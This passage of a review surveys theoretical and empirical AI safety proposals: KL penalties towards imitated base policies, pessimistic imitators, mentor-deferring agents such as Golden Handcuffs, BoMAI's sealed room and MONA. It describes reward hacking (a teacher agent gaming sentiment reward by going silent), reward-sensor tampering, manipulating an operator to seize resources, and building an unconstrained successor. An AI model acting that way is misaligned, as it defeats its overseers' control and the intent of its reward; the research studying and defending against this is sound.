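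KL divergence is useful for safety because any finite limit on it rules out actions that the base policy never takes. A policy that sometimes takes such an action has infinite divergence from the base policy. A limit on total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, does not rule these actions out. With a limit of 1 percent, an agent could seize its reward with probability 1 percent even if the base policy perfectly imitated someone who never would. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent under a total variation limit raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for reward, which is the behaviour the limit was meant to discourage.

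### Close to the imitator but far from the person

The protection depends on the base policy giving unwanted actions zero probability, which an imitator rarely does. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose a trusted person always shows tails, and an imitator shows heads 1 percent of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator has learned well by the usual standard. An agent that also shows heads 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, who never shows heads.

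Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. The developer wants KL(agent‖person) to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee that.

More data increases the penalty only slowly. A Bayesian who starts with no idea how often the person shows heads, and then sees a million tails, still gives heads a probability of about one in a million. An agent that shows heads anyway therefore gets a penalty of only about 20 bits. The penalty would be even smaller in an unfamiliar situation, where fewer of the million observations are relevant.

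### The price of a switch

The main theorem concerns situations that are new to the imitator. The imitator is a Bayes mixture over computable policies, with the same universal prior that AIXI uses over environments. Trusted people choose the actions for a while, the imitator learns from them, and then the agent takes over.

Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far, and U the function the agent maximizes, such as its total reward. Let v be any target below the highest expected value of U that the agent could achieve, as judged by the mixture. Then some policy π beats the target while satisfying

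KL(π‖imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P(h)) bits

K is again the length of the shortest program, P(h) is the probability the mixture gave to the history, and d is a constant that covers the code for planning. The formula in the 2024 preprint divides the sum by log 2, but the proof supports this tighter version.

The proof starts with any program that might describe the demonstrator. A second program does the same until E happens and then switches to pursuing U. The extra instructions take at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum on the right of the formula, so the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the demonstrator can change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the mixture therefore predicts the switch. An agent that makes the switch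 incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however many actions it takes afterwards. If Δ is 30, the mixture gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the total penalty is at most 30 bits.

The last term in the formula is small even though long histories have tiny probabilities, because v can be any target and we can choose one that makes the product a round number. If the history has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), writing down the exponent takes about 20 bits, and seven more are enough to bring the target within 1 percent of the best possible value. Marking where each number ends takes a few more bits.

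The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. But an agent that maximizes U within its budget does at least as well as that policy, so it also gets close to the maximum. It can copy the imitator without using any of its budget until something new happens, then use the whole budget at once. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether a capable agent can get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward, as Cohen had argued with Hutter and Osborne.

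### How large is Δ?

Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. That is small compared with most software, but a planner written in an ordinary programming language would not fit within the budgets in their experiment, which were 10 and 20 nats. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the theorem would not show that a lifetime budget of 20 nats fails.

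A small divergence per token would still be a problem for long-running agents. A budget of 20 nats for 256 tokens, as in the experiment, averages 0.08 nats per token. At the same average, an agent could diverge by about 7,800 nats over 100,000 tokens, and most of that divergence could come from a single switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

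Collecting more data about the demonstrator raises the penalty for the agent's switch only by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. The length of that description grows extremely slowly. For example, the step count reaching a power of two is a simple event, and a new one always occurs before the agent's history has doubled in length. After a million steps, the next is at 2²⁰. After 10¹⁰⁰ steps, it is at 2³³³, and writing 333 takes only about four more bits than writing 20. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

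### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral-8x7B, before any fine-tuning, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher. Each time the student finished a reply, another network rated the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

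The base policy was Mixtral itself. The agent was a single trainable layer that adjusted Mixtral's probabilities for the teacher's next token, and the researchers trained it with PPO for six million steps. They first tried a per-token penalty of fixed strength, as companies do, but couldn't find a suitable strength. Either the agent learned a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence from the base policy in an episode could not exceed a fixed budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

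The agents with 20 nats, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing instead of praising the student, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, but it takes so few tokens that many more replies fit into an episode. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 32 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8. In the same number of tokens, eight friendly exchanges earn 7.2 and 32 empty ones earn 16. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

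The agents used most of their allowed divergence in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the agents could not force the silence as reliably, but they used nearly all of the allowed divergence trying. The researchers then retrained the agents on episodes twice as long without raising the total limit, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, as one would expect if most of the divergence comes from switching to silence.

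The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. For every pair of teachers, it usually chose the one that had departed less from the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

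### Which steps the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues divide their argument into four steps and state which of them the experiment bears out.

| Step | Supported? |
|---|---|
| An imitator gives noticeable probability to things the demonstrator would never do | Yes |
| A reinforcement learner can exploit that probability | Yes |
| Policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe | No |
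| An imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour | Yes |

Silence is probably the optimal policy here, but that isn't why it is simple, since the best policy for a different reward might have been complicated. The agent also goes silent in an ordinary conversation, without any unprecedented event, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the proof in which an agent waits for something new.

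The evidence that the demonstrators would not behave like this is indirect. An agent certain to fall silent would diverge from the real source of the training text by more than 10 nats if the teacher was silent in fewer than one in 22,000 such conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers were silent even that often, so they infer that the agent was further from the demonstrators than from the imitator. This seems reasonable for an agent that always falls silent. If the agent falls silent in half its conversations, the same calculation needs silent teachers to be rarer than about one in two billion, which is much harder to judge by intuition.

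Mixtral may also have been right to predict more silence. A transcript with five blank turns in a row is probably faulty, and its sixth turn is likely to be blank too. A perfect predictor would predict this too, so the low penalty for staying silent doesn't show that Mixtral imitates people badly. The penalty for the first few blank turns is better evidence of how well it imitates them.

Despite these reservations, the experiment offers a plausible explanation for a pattern that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2023. As training moves a model away from its base policy, its true reward first rises and then falls, even when the divergence is still moderate.

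### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, originally designed for a different purpose in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably likely. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

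Suppose a person is directing the warehouse robot in a new situation, and the imitator has three models of what she might do.

| | Confidence | Stack a box | Wait | Hold up the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian imitator (weighted average) | | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Pessimistic imitator (minimum) | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

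The pessimistic imitator asks for help half the time. To hold up the card, an agent must diverge from its base policy by 4.3 bits if that policy is the Bayesian imitator, but no limit on divergence is high enough to allow it if the base policy is the pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models considered gives it. If the person's true policy is among those models, this minimum is never higher than her own probability for the action. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from her, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from her.

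A model stays in the set of reasonably likely models if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely models, where α is a parameter. If the true policy starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the set is at most α/w. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set and leads to more questions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which it takes over from a travel agent who requests restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of her, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which involved a request, it asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem about questions gives a far weaker guarantee. For this problem, it limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum could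 not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step.

### Why nobody has built one for language models

A pessimistic imitator must track every plausible model of the demonstrator, which is impossible for anything as complicated as human writing. Standard training doesn't approximate this, since it rewards a network for good average predictions, not for finding the lowest plausible probability. Cohen and colleagues mention training several networks and taking the minimum of their probabilities, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. The guarantee also assumes that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly, and someone has to set α without knowing w.

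*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that programmers can run today. It draws an output from one of several models at random and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. Suppose two of three models are safe and assign an output a probability of 0.001, while the third assigns it 0.1. The method accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three, which is about 3 percent. After R failed attempts, it returns no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest models, and nobody needs to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe. But even harmless language models may assign such different probabilities to long texts that the method would often return no answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir also have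 not used it as an anchor for reinforcement learning.

Some of the same researchers also took a cautious approach to predicting harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) search for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible, and list open problems to solve before their theorems can be used to build practical guardrails.

A pessimistic anchor would have a drawback even if someone could build it. In a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The commenter added that someone might happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would think of the intermediate steps. Another participant replied that extrapolating from past rewards may be no easier than extrapolating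 from past behaviour. The objection is right about the drawback, and Cohen and colleagues concede that any such penalty could limit superhuman performance. They aim for an agent that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy. Published training recipes have since differed on whether to keep it, especially for models that learn to reason by solving problems with checkable answers. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several recipes that dropped the penalty and two that kept it, all with good results. In one comparison it describes, the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its mathematics scores stopped improving.

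*MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty did not make training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls its removal common practice and reports no over-optimization as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports removing it because two copies of the model did not fit in the computer's memory. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but notes that a weak one, or none, can work better in fields such as mathematics.

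Even when developers keep the penalty, their code may not implement it correctly. Many use GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO estimates the penalty from answers written by a slightly older policy, without correcting for the difference between that policy and the current one, so its updates don't in general follow the intended objective. DeepSeek-V3.2's training includes a correction for this.

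Other developers keep the penalty but change the base policy it is measured against. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend repeatedly replacing the base policy with the agent's latest policy. They proved that with a fixed base policy, or no penalty, a basic policy-gradient method can stall because the best answers become exponentially rare even as average reward rises. When the base policy is repeatedly replaced, the agent can stay close to it at every stage and still reach the highest possible reward.

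Resetting the anchor each round defeats the penalty's purpose as a safety measure. Suppose the base model does something undesirable once in 1,000 answers, and the extra reward for doing it equals β. By Korbak and colleagues' formula, the behaviour appears in 0.27 percent of answers if the anchor stays fixed, but in 96 percent after ten rounds if the anchor is reset each time. Each round looks like a small departure. Huang and colleagues count reaching the maximum reward as a success because they assume that the reward is right.

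### The four questions for an imitated anchor

Real training violates the theorem's assumptions about both the imitated policy and the agent. Neither Mixtral nor any other network is a Bayes mixture over all programs, and no trained agent searches every policy within its budget. The theorem also doesn't cover training with no penalty, or with a penalty measured from a policy that changes during training. These omissions are not reassuring, because such training does even less to keep the agent near human behaviour.

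The theorem holds for any computable reward and any amount of data, but it requires an imitator whose models include some that change their behaviour after a new event. None of the travel agent's 531,441 models does this, so a Bayesian imitator restricted to them would not have this weakness, but it would also fail to imitate a person who did change. Replacing the average with the minimum removes the problem while keeping the full range of programs, as long as the demonstrator's policy is one of them.

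The result should hold fairly well for networks that imitate less than ideally, because the penalty for the switch depends on the logarithm of its probability. If a network gives the switch a thousand times less probability than the ideal imitator would, the penalty rises by only about 10 bits. A probability of exactly zero would block the switch, but the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities never produces an exact zero.

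The teacher experiment could have turned out differently, since a divergence of 20 nats might have led to nothing worse than excessive praise. It covers only six agents, one base model and one deliberately crude reward, and the harm was a rude teacher, not a loss of control. Still, it gives developers a reason to check divergence token by token. The average over an episode would have looked small, but the values for individual tokens would have shown a burst at the start, where the agent abandoned ordinary conversation.

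## An ideal Bayesian agent that defers to mentors

A Bayesian imitator with a universal prior never rules out that the person it copies will change her behaviour after something new happens, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this doubt. Similar doubt about the world can make an agent safer, because an agent that never rules out disaster after a new event has a reason to avoid new events. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) based a proof on this idea in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, so no computer can run it, and nobody has yet built a working approximation.

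Such an agent also needs a way to learn other than trial and error. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of an agent with two unmarked actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. By the time the agent finds out which is which, it can't go back. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore give their agent one or more mentors, who are trusted people or programs that can act in its place.

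### A pessimist with one mentor

The idea builds on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Their agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models. With β at 0.95, the warehouse robot must consider both the Box and Sensor models after its first ten boxes. The worst case is 7.2 for trying the card once and 8 for stacking, so the robot keeps stacking. AIXI would try the card. Cohen and Hutter make this argument about reward tampering only informally, and call for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

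They did prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The chance that it does is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true environment, and c is the relative weight of a model that matches the true environment until the event and gives no reward from then on. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, β must be within about 10⁻³³³ of 1 to keep the chance below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over.

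The agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and sometimes better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### How the handcuffs work

Ebtekar and Cohen used an ordinary average instead of the worst case and changed the range of rewards. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments that give rewards of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from any change.

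Values are discounted averages of reward per step, so stacking boxes has a value of 0.8. Suppose holding up the card gives a reward of −L at every step forever with probability p, and 1 at every step forever otherwise. Its value is then 1 − (L + 1)p. If every available action carries this risk and has a value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

| Worst reward the prior allows | Largest risk the robot accepts to use the card | Risk on every action at which a mentor takes over |
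|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 100% |
| −199 | 0.1% | 1% |
| −1,999 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In familiar situations, the risk fades with experience. At each step, the agent assigns some probability to the next reward being negative or never arriving. If the true environment has a 1,000-bit program, these probabilities add up to at most 693 on average over the agent's whole life. Over a million steps, that is less than 0.07 percent per step.

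Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn good strategies it would not have tried. At step *t* this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a mentor has a 1 percent chance of taking over at the millionth step and stays in control for 230 steps. Mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time at that point, and their share would fall to 10 percent only after about 50 billion steps.

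### How new is this moment?

The safety proof needs a measure of novelty, and Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, a concept from earlier work on the theory of computation. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. The program "halt the first time something covers the sensor" is short, so the moment when the robot first raises the card counts as very new. A program that halts at the 734,219th box usually has to contain that number, which takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

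A moment's stopping probability, M, is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt at that moment. Along any one history, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so fewer than 100 moments can have a stopping probability of 1 percent or more.

The proof resembles the one about the imitator's switch. For every program that halts at the present moment, the universal prior contains environments that behave normally until the program halts and then give a reward of −L forever. These environments have made the same predictions as their normal counterparts up to now, so good experience can't reduce their relative weight. Together they receive at least M/k of the agent's confidence, where k is a constant that accounts for the code joining the two programs. The agent's value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)M/k. If M is at least 2k/(L + 1), this is −1 or less and a mentor takes over. The same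 calculation applies to the history with the next action added, so when the optimizing part of the agent acts, it never chooses an action that makes the moment new enough for M to reach 2k/(L + 1).

It follows that if an event E has a description of K(E) bits, and L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C, the optimizer never causes E before a mentor does. A program must be able to recognize E from the agent's history, but nobody has to write that program or know which events are bad. A larger L extends the guarantee beyond the first occurrence of E. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the proof rules out the optimizer causing E until E has happened 36 times.

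### What protection costs

If an event takes 100 bits to describe, the equivalent of about twelve characters of text, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the constant. If the shortest program that recognizes an event takes up a kilobyte, L must exceed 10²⁴⁶⁶. A catastrophe that is hard to describe may still come with some simpler new event that stops the agent in time, but this isn't guaranteed.

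Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is again the initial weight of the true environment. This limit is finite but grows in proportion to L. Their safety result also implies a minimum, which they don't discuss. The event "another step has begun" happens at every step and has a short description. The optimizer can cause the *n*th occurrence of an event only if

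n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E)−C)

where the logarithm is to base 2. Applied to that event, the formula keeps the optimizer from acting at all until *n* is large enough. The table assumes that the event takes 5 bits to describe, that γ is 0.99 and that the true environment has a 1,000-bit program. The values in the second and last columns still have to be multiplied by 2^C.

| Longest event covered | L | Steps before the optimizer can act | Upper limit on expected safety deferrals |
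|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 430 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10³⁴ |

If "another step has begun" took 50 bits to describe instead of 5, mentors would still have to take the first 700 billion steps in the 100-bit case. During those steps, the agent would be exactly as safe as its mentors, because they would be taking every action.

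The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors the agent seldom consults. The shortfall at each step is how much lower the agent's value is than the value of following that mentor from the same situation. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), so their average shrinks as T^(−1/3), and reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. Because each comparison starts from the agent's current situation, the shortfall doesn't include past damage that no mentor could repair.

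This theorem also weakens as L grows, because its bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum over T steps is at most T, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds that term. This takes about 10¹⁶ steps when L is 199 and about 10¹⁸³ when L is 2¹⁰⁰. The agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but its wait for the optimizer to act follows from the safety proof, so a better analysis of how fast it learns won't remove that wait.

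### What the guarantee depends on

The safety proof holds only if the prior rules nothing out. If the robot considered only Box, Sensor and Chance, none of its hypotheses would include a disaster after the card, so it would try the card whatever the size of L.

The safety proof doesn't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but the capability theorem and the limit on how often the agent defers both do. If the true environment isn't among them, the agent may keep deferring to its mentors forever, but it still won't be the first to cause a simple event. Cohen and Hutter's earlier safety bound, by contrast, depended on the weight of the true environment.

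The mathematics doesn't ensure that the mentors are safe. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor has to act in situations shaped by other policies' actions. For example, a warehouse worker who would never drop a load on anyone might take over a robot that has already stacked its boxes too high.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee without a universal prior or a terrible imagined reward. Its agent can transfer what it learns between similar states, and asks for help when the present state is too far from any it knows. The agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero. Plaut describes a later proof, with Liaw, that replaces the mentor with a safe fallback such as doing nothing. That proof assumes that rewards change gradually as states become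 less familiar, and that states arrive independently of one another. All these agents have a reliable way to recognize novelty. Plaut concedes that the version with a mentor requires exact distances between states, which is unrealistic.

### Would a neural network have the same doubts?

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine learning techniques might implement their agent, if neural networks succeed because they approximate the universal prior. Work by Mingard and colleagues on simplicity bias gives this explanation some support. But a preference for simple hypotheses is not enough to reproduce the agent's caution. The simplest hypothesis that fits the robot's history is probably that boxes will go on earning rewards. The agent is cautious because it also considers many slightly more complex hypotheses in which something goes wrong, and training a network to make one good prediction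 does little to make it keep track of those.

Engineers often estimate a network's uncertainty by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Even if each network were a random draw from an ideal agent's beliefs, ten networks would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent. They would almost certainly miss a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

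Evidence about how neural networks respond to unfamiliar inputs is mixed. *Epistemic Deep Learning* finds that standard networks have no built-in way to represent their own ignorance, while Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights, can represent it better.

 

Methods that keep the weights fixed take less computation, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that their uncertainty is poorly calibrated when the data change. In *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025), researchers blended pairs of handwritten digits, and several Bayesian networks were most uncertain near the midpoint, where the image resembled neither digit.

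*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess that ignores the input. This challenges the common belief that networks are confidently wrong on strange inputs. For a classifier, the constant is a cautious answer. For a network that predicts the robot's future rewards, it is about 0.8, since the training data contains no bad rewards. The network would therefore predict that an unfamiliar situation is as good as usual, while the proof requires it to allow for −L.

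*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trained agent asks for help at the right time. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to run right. The researchers then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for its next action whenever its choice looked uncertain. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and asked most often at the far wall, after running past it. Asking at random times worked better than asking when the agent looked uncertain.

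To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the changed levels to decide when to ask. A program given the screen asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. The agent's network had apparently not represented the coin, because training had not required it to. AIXI keeps its whole history and considers every computable pattern in it, so it could not fail to represent the coin for this reason.

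In a follow-up that Plaut describes, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Several sophisticated novelty detectors, including an ensemble of networks, still did no better than chance. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, which works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm.

Results from language models are somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in more capable models. In another experiment, they told 12 models exactly when to abandon a risky task. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without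 mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, built an approximation of Cohen and Hutter's agent with Cohen's advice. It estimates a range of plausible Q-values for each action and uses a low value from that range to choose what to do, so it rates an action poorly when it has little data on it. In a small grid world surrounded by cliffs, the agent never fell, stopped asking its mentor for help, and outperformed the mentor, which moved at random but safely. This version used a table, in which a new state has no data. The versions with neural networks were unfinished or on hold, according to the project's code page, *Pessimistic Agents*.

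### Successors and useful novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If a task requires a result that has a short description but that no mentor could achieve, the agent won't achieve it either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that the mentors are safe.

They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take over the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem offers some protection, because starting a successor is an event, and the agent can't be the first to cause an event with a short enough description. But mentors who work with computers routinely start programs, so the description would have to distinguish a dangerous successor from an ordinary program, and it may then be far too long for any practical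 L.

### The four questions for an agent with mentors

Any practical version would violate the assumption of unlimited computation. It would probably also violate the assumption that the prior never rules anything out, which the safety proof depends on. Engineers can study whether the mentors are safe, but only in the situations they think to test.

The result holds for several sources of caution. Cohen and Hutter derive caution from a worst case, Ebtekar and Cohen from a terrible imagined reward, and Plaut and his co-authors from distances between states. Nobody has varied the assumption that the agent reliably recognizes novelty, which the CoinRun agents failed to do.

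Small departures from the ideal prior may not matter, because the agent's caution depends on L + 1 multiplied by the probability of disaster. If a network's estimate of that probability is a thousand times too low, a designer can compensate by making L a thousand times larger. But the designer would have to know the size of the error, and the agent would also defer more often wherever the estimate was accurate. No value of L helps if the network assigns zero probability to a disaster because it doesn't represent the feature that signals the disaster.

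No experiment has tested the Golden Handcuffs agent itself. The grid-world results support a related tabular design, while the CoinRun results are evidence against the assumption that trained networks detect novelty. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. Researchers could run the same test on an approximation of Golden Handcuffs and count how often a mentor takes over before the agent reaches the wall.

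## Agents that look only a short way ahead

A designer who can't make an agent wary of new events may still be able to limit how far ahead it plans. Researchers call agents that look only a short way ahead myopic. The warehouse robot's incentive to hold a card in front of its reward sensor grew with the weight it gave to later rewards. A robot that gave weight only to its next reward would try the card only if it were at least 80 percent confident that the sensor determined its reward, because a failed trial would lose it 0.8 in reward, which no later step could make up.

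### BoMAI and its sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a relative of AIXI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Like AIXI, it considers every computable model of the world, so no computer can run it. But it plans only for the rewards of the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. It shares a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in observations and rewards. The operator can press a button to open the door, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

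BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and it plans only for rewards it receives before the operator leaves. Suppose it could persuade the operator to seize a power station for it. AIXI might value the station for the later rewards it could secure, but BoMAI doesn't count those. If BoMAI earns a reward of 0.8 per step and the operator leaves 50 steps early to carry out the plan, it loses 40 units of reward.

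This argument assumes that BoMAI has true beliefs about its situation. The computer stores each reward in memory, so BoMAI might consider one model in which its reward is the number the operator typed and another in which it is whatever the memory holds later. The two models make the same predictions until someone tampers with the memory. If BoMAI acted on the second, it might trick the operator into arranging for someone to tamper with the memory after he left. Cohen and his co-authors conclude more generally that a reassuring diagram of what can affect what doesn't show that an agent in that situation will behave well.

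### A penalty on memory

Their remedy is a prior that favors world-models that use little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A program can save memory by waiting until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. If outside events affect the current rewards, however, the program has to simulate those events during the episode.

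The safety theorem depends on assuming that this simulation always takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if actions in the current episode can't affect that episode's rewards through the outside world. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. They prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes, but less and less often.

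The proof requires β to be small enough that the true model starts with far more weight than all the models that need more memory. If it starts with 100 times their combined weight, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of them forever is at most 1 percent. A smaller β strengthens this guarantee but slows learning, because BoMAI needs more evidence before it prefers a larger model to a smaller one. For example, if the true model would have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ without the memory penalty, β must be about 10⁻³⁰³ for that 1 percent limit, and BoMAI needs about 1,000 bits of evidence for every extra cell of memory. If the true model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude rival, BoMAI needs about a million bits before it prefers the true model.

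Cohen and his co-authors have only informal arguments about how BoMAI behaves before the limit. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and a later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), does not supply the missing proof.

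The memory assumption has a little empirical support. On a public leaderboard of simulated control tasks, successful agents tended to use wider networks for larger environments. One agent needed a width of only 8 for a pendulum with three state variables, while two walking tasks with 24 variables required widths of 400 and 1,600. Cohen and his co-authors offer these figures only to show that researchers can test the assumption. A proper test would compare the memory needed to model an environment with the memory needed to model both it and its surroundings.

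### From the sealed room to a training method

Nobody knows how to give a neural network this prior, but engineers can still train it so that an action earns no reward for its later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps that produce it only in combination.

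Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximize the expected value of

r_i + γ · r_{i+1} + γ² · r_{i+2} + …

MONA instead maximizes

r_i + A_i

Here A_i is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer.

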